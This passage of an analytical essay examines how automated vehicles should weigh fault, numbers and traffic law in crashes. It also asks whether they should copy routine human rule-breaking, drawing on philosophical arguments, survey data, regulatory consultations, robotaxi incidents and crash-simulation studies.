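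The rights version faces a further difficulty. Foot thought that the driver of a runaway trolley has equal duties not to kill the five and not to kill the one, and so should minimise deaths. Hübner and White reply that the designer of an algorithm is arguably more like a bystander than a driver. But a robotaxi company put its vehicle on the road, unlike a bystander, who did not set the trolley moving.

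### Places where people should be safe

In *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Lawlor (2021) argues that a vehicle should not swerve to avoid someone in its path if swerving would put anyone else at risk. The argument depends mainly on where people are, which a vehicle can detect more easily than what they were thinking.

In Lawlor's main example, seven adults are waiting to cross a road. One sees a car coming, judges correctly that she has time, and runs into the empty far lane. Five others follow too late, and the last stays on the pavement. The car cannot stop. It can hit the five, swerve into the woman in the far lane, or swerve onto the pavement and hit the person who waited.

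A planner that only counted casualties would rate the two swerves equally. Lawlor expects most people to find driving onto the pavement much worse, and explains this by calling the pavement a "safe space", which a vehicle may not enter if that endangers someone. He extends this protection to the woman in the far lane, because she is out of the car's way and not "somewhere she should not be". If cars swerved to save the greater number, the five people who followed her would in effect cause her death.

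Fault could explain this example too, but Lawlor gives others in which it does not settle the matter:

- A gust of wind blows two pedestrians into the road. Neither is to blame, but Lawlor still thinks the car should not swerve onto the pavement and hit a third.
- A motorcyclist with a passenger runs a red light. The car can hit the motorcycle or swerve into a cyclist in the cycle lane. The passenger is innocent, but keeping the passenger safe was the motorcyclist's responsibility, and the car's responsibility is not to endanger the cyclist.

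Lawlor also counts the inside of a lawfully driven car as a safe space, so the car should not drive off a cliff to spare pedestrians who have left the pavement, "whether through their own risky behaviour or by accident". Kauppinen, by contrast, would put most of the risk on the passenger when the pedestrian is blameless. They disagree about whether getting into a car makes a person responsible for the danger it brings.

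A milder policy is possible in everyday driving, where the risks are small. Tolksdorf and colleagues' collective setting puts slightly more risk on the vehicle, which they consider consistent with how people drive. Passengers might accept this more readily than a rule that would send them into a ravine.

Lawlor's rule would also give careful people more control over their own safety, because another pedestrian's recklessness could not make a car swerve into them. He suggests this might encourage caution and so make roads safer overall, but his argument does not depend on that effect. It may be small, since anyone who runs in front of a car already risks death.

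### When far more people are at risk

The rule is hardest to accept when a small risk to one person would remove a large risk to several. Lawlor confronts this with an example adapted from Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids. A heavy truck appears in front of a car with five passengers. If the car stays in its lane, there is a 90% chance of a collision, which would give each passenger a 40% chance of dying. If it swerves, there is a 10% chance that it hits a pedestrian on the pavement, who would then have a 10% chance of dying. The expected deaths are:

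- Staying in the lane: 5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 1.8
- Swerving: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

Lawlor opposes the swerve even though staying in the lane causes 180 times as many expected deaths. He compares swerving to performing a procedure on a healthy man without his consent to save five patients, when the procedure has a 1% chance of killing him. Most people would condemn a surgeon who did this, although the numbers are similar.

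The comparison is open to challenge because the surgeon uses the man's body to save the others, while the car does not use the pedestrian, since its passengers would be just as safe if the pavement were empty. Paulo and Kirchmair (2025) rely on a similar contrast in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*. According to Hölzer's review of the book, they would allow a vehicle to turn away from a larger group and towards a smaller one, but would not allow anyone to steer an occupied microcar into the path of a runaway vehicle to stop it.

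Hölzer objects that philosophers have never agreed on why these cases differ, and that Thomson later gave up the view that a bystander may divert the trolley. Both points are reasons for caution about the contrast, but neither explains why a 1% risk to one person should outweigh a 36% risk to each of five.

Lawlor allows a swerve that imposes only a "negligible" risk, which he says must be far below 1%, but he gives no exact figure. A regulator who adopted the rule would have to choose a threshold, and that choice would decide many of the difficult cases. Kauppinen is more flexible, since he accepts that preventing a catastrophe can justify harming someone who is not liable.

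### Braking as the default

Hölzer reaches a conclusion close to Lawlor's, but bases it on the limits of the technology. A vehicle that swerves has to predict how everyone nearby will react, including people it has not detected. If it leaves the road, it may lose grip, roll over or hit an obstacle. Braking in the lane adds fewer unknowns, so Hölzer argues that it should be the default response when a crash seems imminent.

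He finds support in UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems. As Hölzer summarises it, the regulation allows an evasive manoeuvre only under three conditions:

- The manoeuvre is at least as safe for the vehicle's occupants and other road users as braking.
- It does not cause a collision with another vehicle or road user in the vehicle's predicted path.
- It does not force a vehicle in the target lane to brake unmanageably hard.

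None of these conditions depends on who caused the danger. They would probably rule out the swerve in the scene with the parked cars, but this is not certain. The swerve is safer than braking for the group as a whole but more dangerous for the oncoming driver, so it may or may not meet the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on whether a 2% chance of a head-on crash counts as causing a collision.

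Hölzer also finds it "ethically questionable" to weigh the lives of law-abiding people against those of the people who caused the danger. A vehicle that brakes in its lane usually leaves the risk with the person who stepped into the road, without having to determine whether that person was at fault.

Braking leaves the risk with the person at fault only when that person is in the vehicle's path. If a speeding driver forces a blameless cyclist into the lane, braking leaves the risk with the cyclist. Hölzer also recommends braking only for as long as vehicles cannot manage the uncertainties of swerving. His technical argument will therefore weaken as prediction improves, whereas Lawlor's would apply even to a vehicle that predicted perfectly.

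### Small faults and blameless mistakes

Many people would object that a pedestrian who steps into the road while looking at a phone does not deserve to die. Kauppinen can reply that nobody is punishing the pedestrian, and that since someone has to bear the risk, it is fairer for the person who created it to do so.

That reply is convincing when the two possible injuries are equally serious, but less so when they are not. If the vehicle could save the pedestrian's life by breaking an oncoming driver's wrist, the pedestrian's momentary carelessness seems too small a fault to rule that out. Kauppinen's own view is similar. He discusses a careful driver whose car goes out of control and threatens to kill a pedestrian. If the pedestrian could save herself in a way that meant the driver lost a leg rather than his life, Kauppinen thinks she should do so, even if she lost a finger.

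Some people also break traffic rules without being at fault. A six-year-old who chases a ball into the road, or a person with dementia who walks into traffic, does not meet Kauppinen's conditions for responsibility. His argument therefore does not justify a planner that gives less protection to everyone who breaks a rule.

To correctly assign more of the risk to the person who broke the rule, the vehicle would have to recognise blame, often in less than a second. Kauppinen thinks this is beyond present and near-future vehicles because it requires "sophisticated mind-reading capabilities". Lawlor doubts that software could distinguish someone who stepped into the road from someone pushed into it by the wind or another person.

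Even a fairly good classifier would make serious mistakes. Suppose that 30 of every 100 people who step out illegally are blameless, and that the vehicle classifies 80% of each group correctly. It would identify 56 of the 70 at fault, but give less protection to 6 of the 30 who were blameless.

Kauppinen concludes that there is some reason to restrict automated driving where vehicles often meet pedestrians and human drivers. One compromise is to have a person take control in such places, although he accepts that this would probably lead to more accidents. This is not a promising solution, because a robotaxi has no driver, and a driver in an emergency has no more time than the software to judge recklessness, even though people may be good at this in daily life.

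An automated vehicle can detect who is vulnerable more easily than who is to blame. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that weighs road users' competing claims to safety. One possible policy is to favour the most vulnerable person whenever a collision is unavoidable, but this could favour a reckless pedestrian over a careful driver.

### Counting a lawbreaker's harm for less

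Jenkins's "legality-adjusted aggregate harm minimisation" is a compromise in which both fault and numbers count. One way to write it is to add a weight *wᵢ* to the earlier formula for expected harm:

H(*a*) = Σ *wᵢ* × *pᵢ*(*a*) × *sᵢ*(*a*)

The weight is 1 for people who obeyed the law and lower for people who broke it. In the scene with the parked cars, the planner brakes only if the pedestrian's weight multiplied by 0.05 is less than 0.008, which requires a weight below 0.16. The pedestrian's death would then count for less than a sixth of anyone else's, so a modest discount for fault would not change the decision.

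The number of lawbreakers also matters. If each lawbreaker has a weight of one half and all the risks are equal, the truck in Kauppinen's first case would hit one reckless man rather than Sven. But it would hit Sven rather than all three reckless men, because together they count as one and a half people. The truck would spare Sven regardless of how many reckless people it had to hit only if their weight were zero, which few people would accept.

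Uncertainty about blame reduces the discount further. If 30% of people who step out are blameless and the vehicle cannot identify them, the average weight on harm to the whole group is at least 0.3, even if harm to those at fault counts for nothing. That is above 0.16, so the planner still swerves. Legality-adjusted planning may therefore differ little from ordinary harm minimisation unless the vehicle has good evidence of fault.

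Jenkins acknowledges that setting the weights would be difficult. A driver slightly over the speed limit is presumably less liable than one who plays "chicken" with an automated car, and society would have to decide how much less.

A discount seems most justified in the game of chicken, because the other driver is creating the danger on purpose. In the earlier example, giving way was also safer for the passengers, so fault made no difference. Suppose instead that a motorcyclist rides at a car with one passenger. If the car brakes in its lane, the rider has a 10% chance of dying and the passenger a 0.1% chance. If the car leaves the road, the rider is safe but the passenger has a 2% chance of dying.

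An ordinary harm-minimising planner leaves the road, because 0.02 is less than 0.101. Doing so protects the rider, who is threatening the passenger, but makes the passenger 20 times as likely to die. A legality-adjusted planner stays in its lane if the rider's weight is below 0.19. Lawlor's rule also favours staying, as do Kauppinen's principles if the rider is acting deliberately.

A policy of staying in the lane would also make it harder for aggressive drivers to force automated vehicles aside. But it deters only drivers who know about it and believe it, and if deterrence fails, someone may die. Prosecuting aggressive drivers, with the vehicle's recordings as evidence, would discourage them without relying on the threat of a crash.

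### What the public prefers

Surveys suggest that many people want vehicles to favour those who follow the rules, though the size of the majority depends on the question. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) varied their online dilemmas in nine ways, including whether pedestrians crossed legally or jaywalked, to estimate the effect of each separately. People tended to spare pedestrians who crossed legally, but the three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

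The Moral Machine gave people only two options, so they could not ask for equal treatment directly. Bigman and Gray (2020) added that option in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. In their first study, with 2,352 people in the US and the UK, 87.7% of those who had to choose between men and women saved the women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so. Equal treatment was also the most common answer on lawfulness.

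The wording may have favoured the equal-treatment option, because the other two options mentioned killing and it did not. In a second study, with 843 US participants, Bigman and Gray reworded that option to say that the vehicle would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the vehicle to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

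That is a narrow majority, and with 843 participants the margin of sampling error is about 3.4 percentage points. The sample also came from an online panel that may not represent the US population. The result shows that changing the wording can reverse the most common answer.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues provide further evidence in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, using data from 585,531 Moral Machine users who had set a slider for each preference. The midpoint meant equal treatment, but users still strongly preferred to spare pedestrians who were crossing legally. The sliders' starting positions were based on each user's earlier answers, which may have influenced the result, but the pattern was similar among users who had moved them.

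It is unclear whether people think the number of lives saved should count. Hölzer says Paulo and Kirchmair report that 81.6% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted to save as many lives as possible even when they could choose equal treatment. Hölzer reads the supplementary data for the second study as showing that 81.6% chose equal treatment and 17.9% chose to save more lives. But Bigman and Gray describe lawfulness as the only substantial change from their first study, in which saving more lives was the most common answer. If Hölzer is right, Bigman and Gray's summary overlooked a second large change, from saving more lives to equal treatment.

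Equal treatment also leaves open what a vehicle should do. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) reports what people thought of three ways to ignore personal characteristics: choosing at random, alternating between the options, and staying on course. Participants found staying on course the most attractive, which gives some support to Lawlor and Hölzer. But the dilemmas concerned age, gender and status, so the study does not show whether people would want a vehicle to stay on course towards a child who had run into the road.

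None of these surveys can show that a lawbreaker ought to bear more of the risk, and people's answers may partly reflect the law. *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine* (Huang, 2019) found evidence that the presence of a law can influence people's moral intuitions about a driverless car that sacrifices its passenger. If people favour lawful pedestrians partly because the law does, their preference gives the law little independent support.

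The survey questions also leave out much of what the philosophers disagree about. A jaywalker in a survey could be drunk, lost or a young child. Hübner and White point out that the pictures in such studies generally show people who are already on the road or stepping onto it, so the answers are little evidence of what people think about bystanders on the pavement. The 53.1% figure also doesn't show how many lawbreakers people would sacrifice to save one person who had obeyed the rules.

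Surveys are more useful for predicting which policies the public will reject, and for choosing between policies that are already defensible on other grounds. Paulo and Kirchmair propose such a method. As Hölzer describes it, a policy has more support the better it fits both public preferences and established moral theories, and human rights decide unclear cases. This works fairly well for age, because most jurisdictions ban age discrimination. It is less helpful for lawfulness, which concerns what people did rather than who they are. Hölzer notes that the book does not discuss the public's preference for sparing those who obey the law.

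## Should automated vehicles break the rules that human drivers routinely break?

Most traffic offences happen when no crash is imminent. Drivers keep up with traffic moving slightly over the limit, roll through stop signs, cross a solid line to pass a parked van, and stop in a bus zone to let someone out. The necessity defence does not cover these breaches because they don't prevent imminent harm, and Principle 2A from D'Amato and colleagues forbids them. But a vehicle that never commits them will drive differently from almost everyone around it.

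### The case for driving as people do

Gerdes and Thornton observe that human drivers do not treat traffic laws as absolute limits. Drivers in cities cross a double yellow line to get round a double-parked car, and some use the shoulder to pass a car waiting to turn left. On a highway, they choose a speed by balancing a quicker trip against the likelihood and cost of a ticket. Habits like these are the basis for Gerdes and Thornton's proposal to treat traffic law as a cost.

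Gerdes and Thornton's main reason for having automated vehicles copy human drivers' routine rule-breaking is that other people expect it. A driver stuck behind a car doing the speed limit in the left lane of a freeway will be just as annoyed if the car is driving itself. People also plan their journeys expecting drivers to apply the rules loosely. If automated vehicles applied them rigidly and slowed everyone down, the public might turn against the technology. Gerdes and Thornton admit that the idea of programming a vehicle to bend the law systematically is "somewhat unsettling".

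Google's self-driving cars, from the project that later became Waymo, at first waited at four-way stops for other drivers to stop completely, which many never did. Google then programmed the cars to inch forward to show that they intended to go, which broke no rule. But Dmitri Dolgov, then the project's lead software engineer, told Reuters in 2014 that the cars could exceed the speed limit by up to 10 mph when surrounding traffic was speeding, because going slower could be dangerous.

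Human drivers break rules partly because they are rarely caught, so their habits are a weaker precedent for automated vehicles than they seem. Suppose a driver who speeds on a certain road has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $200 fine. The expected cost is 20 cents, which may be less than the value of saving even a minute. But Reed and colleagues point out that automated vehicles record their own speed and location, so every breach is identifiable. If the authorities fined every breach, the expected cost would be $200, and a planner that weighed fines against time saved would stop speeding.

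### Which habits to copy

The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids agree that mixed traffic creates a real problem. Automated vehicles follow rules strictly, human drivers bend them, and each has trouble predicting the other. Nyholm and Smids describe three strategies for dealing with this:

- Make automated vehicles drive more like people.
- Keep a person involved in situations that automated vehicles handle badly.
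- Make people drive more like automated vehicles.

They think the debate has focused too much on making vehicles imitate people, and that developers should not copy human habits that are illegal or immoral. Their main example is speeding, which raises the risk to others above the level that society has democratically agreed to. A vehicle could still learn from people how to merge smoothly without also learning how fast they drive.

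Keeping a person involved is unfair if the task is too hard for most people, such as taking over in the last second before a crash. It is better suited to everyday rule-bending. A robotaxi behind a parked van has time to ask a remote operator whether to go round, which would also resolve the blocked-lane deadlock described earlier. But an operator has no more right than a driver to break the rule, so this helps only where the law leaves room for judgement.

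To make people drive more like automated vehicles, governments could require speed limiters or alcohol interlocks in ordinary cars. Some drivers would object that this takes away their freedom, as a Canadian truck driver argued in court when ordered to use a limiter. Nyholm and Smids reply that nobody has a legal or moral freedom to speed, so a limiter removes only the physical ability to do it. A more philosophical objection is that human dignity includes choosing for oneself to obey the law. Nyholm and Smids answer that drivers would still choose whether to obey many other rules, and that respecting people's dignity also includes protecting their lives.

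Nyholm and Smids argue that if automated vehicles prove much safer, people who keep driving themselves will have a duty to take extra precautions. The European Union has taken a small step in this direction. Since July 2024 it has required speed assistance in all new cars, although drivers can override it. Until such technology is widespread and drivers cannot override it, automated vehicles will share the road with people who speed.

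### Whether keeping to the limit is dangerous

The best-known evidence that slow vehicles are dangerous comes from David Solomon of the US Bureau of Public Roads. In 1964 he compared the speeds of about 10,000 drivers involved in crashes on rural highways with ordinary traffic speeds on the same roads. The crash rate was lowest for vehicles travelling at about the average speed or slightly above it, and rose steeply for both faster and slower ones. Supporters of driving with the flow often summarise this U-shaped curve as "variance kills".

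One possible explanation is that differences in speed lead to more overtaking. Suppose there are 10 vehicles per kilometre travelling in the same direction as an automated vehicle, half of them at 105 km/h and half at 125 km/h. If the automated vehicle keeps to a limit of 100 km/h, other vehicles will overtake it about 150 times in 100 km. If it drives at 115 km/h, there will be about 87 overtaking manoeuvres over the same distance, half of them by the automated vehicle.

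Critics of Solomon's study note that the crash speeds came largely from estimates by drivers and police. Many of the slow vehicles were also turning or had just joined the road, so their manoeuvres may have caused the crashes. When later American researchers left out turning vehicles, the extra risk at low speeds shrank considerably.

Craig Kloeden and colleagues in Australia avoided some of these problems in 2001 by reconstructing rural crashes and counting only vehicles that had been travelling freely. Vehicles moving more slowly than average had a lower risk of a crash causing injury. At 10 km/h above the average, the risk more than doubled. This is much better evidence about a vehicle that keeps to the limit, but the study included only 83 vehicles that had crashed. It also measured only each vehicle's risk of crashing itself, so it would miss a crash between two other drivers trying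 to pass a slow vehicle.

Some organisations argued for matching traffic speed when Britain consulted on automated vehicles. According to the Scottish Law Commission's analysis of the responses, Transport Canada cited research linking speed differences to collisions, and the insurer Zurich pointed to the A9 in Scotland, where safety improved after the speed limit for heavy lorries rose from 40 to 50 mph. The A9 is weak evidence, because the authorities introduced average-speed cameras there at about the same time. Even if the higher limit did help, that would be a reason to change a bad speed limit legally, as Scotland did, rather than to ignore it.

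The evidence therefore gives little support to a general policy of speeding with the flow. The effect of a slow vehicle on the traffic behind it is less clear, particularly on a road with one lane in each direction. On such a road, an automated vehicle could reduce the pressure to overtake without speeding, by pulling over where it is safe when a long queue forms behind it.

### Speeding within a tolerance

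In 2018, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked whether automated vehicles should ever mount the kerb, exceed the speed limit or edge through pedestrians. On speeding, they considered only small excesses. British police guidelines treat a fixed penalty as appropriate only when a driver exceeds the limit by at least 10% plus 2 mph, which means 35 mph in a 30 mph zone and 79 mph on a motorway. The Commissions asked whether automated vehicles should have the same tolerance.

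Of the 123 people and organisations that responded on whether automated vehicles should ever speed, about 60 said they never should, and a similar number would allow it in some circumstances. The motoring organisation RAC reported more support among the 2,201 motorists it polled. Of these, 68% would allow automated vehicles to speed within the tolerance to maintain traffic flow, 75% to avoid braking sharply where the limit drops, and 85% for safety, for example to overtake quickly and avoid a collision.

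The overtaking argument has some force, because a faster vehicle spends less time in the oncoming lane. To gain 60 m on a lorry travelling at 50 mph, a vehicle needs about 13 seconds at the limit of 60 mph, but less than 8 at 68 mph, the top of the tolerance. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety replied that the software should avoid such situations. If the vehicle can overtake safely only by speeding, it can stay behind the lorry. An oncoming car might still appear halfway through the manoeuvre, but a collision would then be imminent, and the necessity defence might apply without any everyday tolerance.

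Avoiding sharp braking is an even weaker reason to let automated vehicles exceed the speed limit. Slowing gently from 50 to 30 mph, at 1.5 m/s², takes about 107 m. A vehicle with the speed limits in its map can start braking that far ahead, so it needs a tolerance only when a temporary limit appears without warning.

Opponents also argued that the tolerance was never meant as permission to speed. The transport researcher Phil Goodwin told the Commissions that it allowed for inaccurate speedometers and brief human inattention, neither of which should affect an automated vehicle. Transport Systems Catapult, a British innovation centre, warned that manufacturers would compete to offer faster journeys, so the top of the tolerance would become the new limit.

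Reed and colleagues report a compromise that would allow speeding for at most 5 or 10 seconds. This would let a vehicle finish overtaking, but not keep up with speeding traffic for long. The compromise fits the safety argument better than a permanent tolerance for speeding does, although developers would still have to specify when the vehicle could speed.

### Rolling stops and assertive driving

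With the rolling-stop feature mentioned earlier, Tesla programmed a common human habit into its cars. The feature was part of Full Self-Driving Beta, a driver-assistance system that requires constant supervision. It worked only at four-way stops where every road entering the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less, visibility was good, and the system detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. In early 2022, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla agreed to recall nearly 54,000 vehicles to remove the feature. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by it.

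With the reaction time and braking used earlier, a car travelling at the feature's top speed of 5.6 mph can stop in less than 2 m, so the danger is small if the system detects everyone. But all of Tesla's conditions depended on the same sensors and software that might miss a pedestrian, and the feature saved only a few seconds per junction.

In October 2025, after the recall, NHTSA began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas because of reports that the system had run red lights and driven into the wrong lane. Tesla probably did not choose these behaviours deliberately, as it had chosen rolling stops. By then the company had switched to a learned driving model, which makes it harder to tell whether a violation is a perception error, a habit copied from human drivers or something else.

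Waymo has also become less cautious. A Waymo manager told The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that the company had been making its cars more assertive because cars that were too passive disrupted traffic. Assertive driving can be legal, like Google's solution at four-way stops. But police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn that September, and the company later recalled software after its cars had passed stopped school buses. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF While Another Drives* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a Waymo filmed in November 2026 trying to get round highway patrol cars on a freeway.

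These incidents suggest a practical difficulty with imitating human drivers. A developer who makes a vehicle less hesitant has to make sure it still hesitates in front of a school bus or a police roadblock. The incidents do not establish that Waymo programmed its cars to break the law, or that greater assertiveness caused what happened.

### Crossing a line to pass a cyclist

Suryana and colleagues used their scene with the cyclist and the double yellow lines to find out how specialists would handle such an everyday conflict. They invited 35 experts and interviewed the 18 who agreed, 12 from universities and six from industry. Seven worked in the Netherlands, six in the US, four in the UK and one in Israel. Their fields included motion planning, ethics, psychology, safety and law.

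The only expert who said the vehicle should stay behind the cyclist was also the only legal specialist. Several others said it should overtake. They thought following would frustrate the passenger and the drivers behind, would increase emissions and might lead to risky behaviour. Some added that a car following closely can make a cyclist uncomfortable, although the vehicle could also avoid this by dropping back.

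The interview questions asked the 18 experts what the road users would do next, and only some went on to say what the vehicle ought to do, so their answers are not a vote on what it should do. Many of those who predicted overtaking assumed that a human driver would take control, which is impossible in a robotaxi. One British expert thought overtaking would be legal anyway. In Britain, drivers may cross a solid line to pass a cyclist travelling at 10 mph or less, if the road is clear. Lawmakers elsewhere could adopt a similar exception, and a law-abiding vehicle could then overtake without its developer having to decide which laws to ignore.

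From the interviews, Suryana and colleagues derived a framework with three guidelines:

1. The vehicle must always put safety first.
2. Where strict compliance would get in the way of comfort, efficiency or the environment, the vehicle should take the practical option, provided that safety is fully maintained.
3. Obeying the law remains the default, but the vehicle may depart from it within careful limits when a rule conflicts with a more important value.

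Deciding when safety is "fully maintained" is difficult. Suppose the vehicle travels at 40 km/h and the cyclist at 20 km/h. If the vehicle must gain 30 m to pass, it spends about 5.4 seconds in the oncoming lane and covers 60 m. An oncoming car at 60 km/h would cover another 90 m in that time, so the vehicle needs at least 150 m of clear road ahead. Double yellow lines often mark places where drivers cannot see that far. In the experts' scene, the opposite lane was empty but no safe passing zone was visible, so the lane might not have stayed empty for long.

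Staying behind the cyclist delays the passenger by 90 seconds per kilometre. Over a short distance, avoiding a head-on crash is worth that delay. Over several kilometres with a clear view, the case for crossing is much stronger. The framework would probably allow it, but D'Amato and colleagues would do so only if the traffic code could be read to permit it.

The experts did not want vehicles to copy everything that human drivers do. One safety consultant favoured matching traffic speeds, even above the limit, when strict compliance increased the risk, but said that vehicles should obey the rules at roundabouts where local drivers ignore them. This is close to Nyholm and Smids's view that each habit needs its own justification, although they would reject the speeding.

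### Mounting the pavement and edging through a crowd

Drivers in a narrow street sometimes mount the kerb to let an ambulance through. The Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users, advises against this but does not prohibit it. The Road Traffic Act 1988 contains the emergency exception described earlier, but the Scottish Law Commission notes that a similar offence in England and Wales, under the Highway Act 1835, has none. An automated vehicle that strictly followed the 1835 Act would have to stay on the road and might block the ambulance.

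In the consultation, 56% of 124 responses were in favour of letting automated vehicles mount the kerb for an emergency vehicle. Many of the responses came from companies or campaign groups, so the figure does not measure public opinion.

Mounting the pavement to make way for an ambulance is less risky than swerving onto it to avoid a collision, because the vehicle can do it slowly. The Confederation of Passenger Transport suggested a maximum of about 5 km/h on the pavement. A vehicle moving that slowly can stop in less than a metre, whereas one that swerves onto the kerb at 50 km/h may burst a tyre or hit someone its sensors could not see. The road safety charity Brake opposed any sudden manoeuvre onto the pavement, but accepted a slow one to let emergency vehicles pass if the developer had shown it was safe.

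Disabled people may be at risk even if a vehicle mounts the pavement at low speed. In a poll by Disability Equality Scotland, 28 people (80% of those who answered) said that automated vehicles should never mount the pavement. One pointed out that deaf and blind people might not know that an emergency vehicle was nearby. Requiring the automated vehicle to wait until the pavement beside it is empty would address much of this concern. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders expected the need to mount the pavement to disappear once emergency vehicles could warn other vehicles electronically, early enough for them to move aside.

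Several organisations, including the Automobile Association and the Crown Prosecution Service, would have left the decision to a person in the vehicle. This does not work for robotaxis, and it does little to help an ambulance if the person is asleep or takes too long to understand what is happening.

The consultation's most unpopular suggestion was that a vehicle might edge through a group of pedestrians, at some risk of injuring anyone who did not move. About 60 of the 125 respondents strongly opposed it, and about 30 argued for it, mostly with conditions. The strongest supporter was Charles Fox, who later ran the experiment in which volunteers played chicken with a real vehicle. The Freight Transport Association would allow edging only when the pedestrians were already moving, since people standing still might be unable to move or might be gathered round a casualty. Apollo Vehicle Safety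 distinguished between creeping forward to encourage people to give way and deliberately making contact with them, which it thought was unlikely ever to be acceptable.

### Stopping illegally for passengers

Parking tickets are the clearest record of a robotaxi fleet repeatedly breaking rules. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) reports that San Francisco issued Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and July 17, 2026, with fines totalling $957,008. The most common offence, with 2,038 tickets, was stopping in a transit zone. Others included obstructing traffic, double parking and blocking bike lanes.

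Tickets rose from about 80 a week in 2025 to about 146 a week in 2026. Waymo's fleet was also growing, so the increase does not show that each car broke the rules more often. The tickets also undercount offences, since an officer has to notice a car before it drives away.

Herger, who writes in favour of robotaxis, blames the city more than the company. Most of these cars had stopped for passengers rather than parked. San Francisco requires taxis to stop within 12 inches of the kerb and away from bus stops, hydrants, driveways and bike lanes. Herger argues that a robotaxi can rarely find a legal space close to its passenger because nearly 500,000 vehicles are registered in the city.

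This is a fair point about crowded streets in general, but the tickets were not evenly spread. Three locations accounted for 1,234 of them, or about 15%, and one address near Fisherman's Wharf for 577. Waymo knows where its cars get tickets, so it could have them stop round the corner or ask the city for a loading zone. A longer walk would be a minor inconvenience for most passengers but a serious obstacle for some, so the company might reserve the closest stops for those who need them.

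The fines give Waymo little financial reason to do this. At an average of $115 each, 146 tickets a week cost about $16,800, or about $14 per car for a Bay Area fleet that Herger puts at more than 1,200 cars. A planner that treated the law purely as a cost, as Gerdes and Thornton suggested, and set that cost equal to the fine would often choose to stop illegally. Waymo told Gazetteer SF that it was cooperating with the city and learning from its cars' mistakes (*Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets*, 2026).

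Austin has the same problem as San Francisco. *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin* (Popa, 2026) reports $9,325 in parking fines there, including fines for 64 violations in tow-away zones. One car had stopped in a space reserved for disabled people.

The harm from these stops varies. A car that spends 30 seconds in an empty loading bay at night inconveniences nobody, while one that blocks a bike lane at rush hour forces cyclists into moving traffic. A harm-minimising planner would treat the two differently, but a strictly law-abiding one would avoid both. A planner that maximises safety would also avoid the bike lane, even if the passenger then has to walk, because the cyclists would bear the risk of a stop that benefits only the passenger and the company.

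## How many crashes can a vehicle prevent when others are at fault?

The choice between the three goals matters because an automated vehicle in mixed traffic can obey every rule and still meet drivers who run red lights and children who run out between cars. Researchers have used records of past crashes, simulations and, more recently, data from driverless fleets to estimate how many of the resulting crashes the vehicle can avoid.

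### Crashes that better perception would not prevent

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, published an early estimate in *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020). Its researchers reviewed more than 5,000 police-reported crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing and someone called the emergency medical services. They sorted the drivers' failings into five groups: perceiving, predicting, planning, carrying out a manoeuvre, and incapacity through drink, illness or sleep.

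The researchers then imagined that every vehicle drove itself. They assumed that these vehicles would prevent a crash only if perception errors were its sole cause (23% of crashes) or a driver was incapacitated (10%). The other two-thirds might still happen if the vehicles made the same decisions about risk as people. Planning errors, such as speeding and illegal manoeuvres, contributed to about 40% of the crashes. IIHS concluded that vehicles would prevent most crashes only if designers put safety ahead of riders' preferences, for example by making vehicles drive more slowly than a person would where there are many pedestrians or visibility is poor.

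The estimate of one-third depends on the assumption that automated vehicles would copy human decisions. An industry group, Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, objected to this assumption, according to Awesome Capital's *Self-driving cars could only prevent a third of U.S. crashes* (2020). Jessica Cicchino, one of the IIHS researchers, accepted that the result depended on the programming. She said in Transport Topics' *Study: Autonomous Vehicles Won’t Make Roads Completely Safe* that vehicles would prevent more crashes if they obeyed all traffic laws, including speed limits. Legal compliance would therefore prevent some of the remaining crashes, but IIHS did not estimate how many. The study is also of little help with mixed traffic, because its scenario has no human drivers to make mistakes.

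### Fatal crashes replayed with different software

Waymo's researchers studied other people's mistakes more directly in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021). They started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017, and could reconstruct and simulate 72 of them, all on roads with speed limits of 45 mph or less. They then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software, 52 times as the initiator and 39 times as the responder. They ran each simulation five times and kept the worst result.

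When the software took the place of the driver who had initiated the crash, it avoided the collision every time and never needed to brake or steer urgently. It did not repeat the human drivers' errors, which were running red lights, turning left into gaps that were too small or drifting out of their lanes.

The 39 responder simulations had more varied results:

- In 20, the software avoided the crash without an urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing gradually as another vehicle began to turn.
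- In 12, it avoided the crash by braking harder than about 4.9 m/s² or by steering sharply.
- In 4, it still crashed, but with a lower risk of serious injury.
- In 3, the outcome did not change, because another driver ran into the vehicle from behind.

The four less severe crashes all involved a driver who turned left across the vehicle's path at the last moment. In one, the software cut the impact speed from 39 to 13 mph and the risk of a serious injury from 11% to 0.7%. In another, it cut the speed only from 43 to 35 mph, and the risk remained at 37%. The software avoided all ten crashes in which it responded to a pedestrian, although nine of the pedestrians were crossing without the right of way.

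Many of the original drivers may have been drunk or distracted, so the same team compared Waymo's software with a model of a sober, attentive human driver. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) covers the 16 responder simulations in which the software made an urgent manoeuvre, whether or not it avoided the crash. The software avoided 12 of these crashes, and the modelled human avoided 10.

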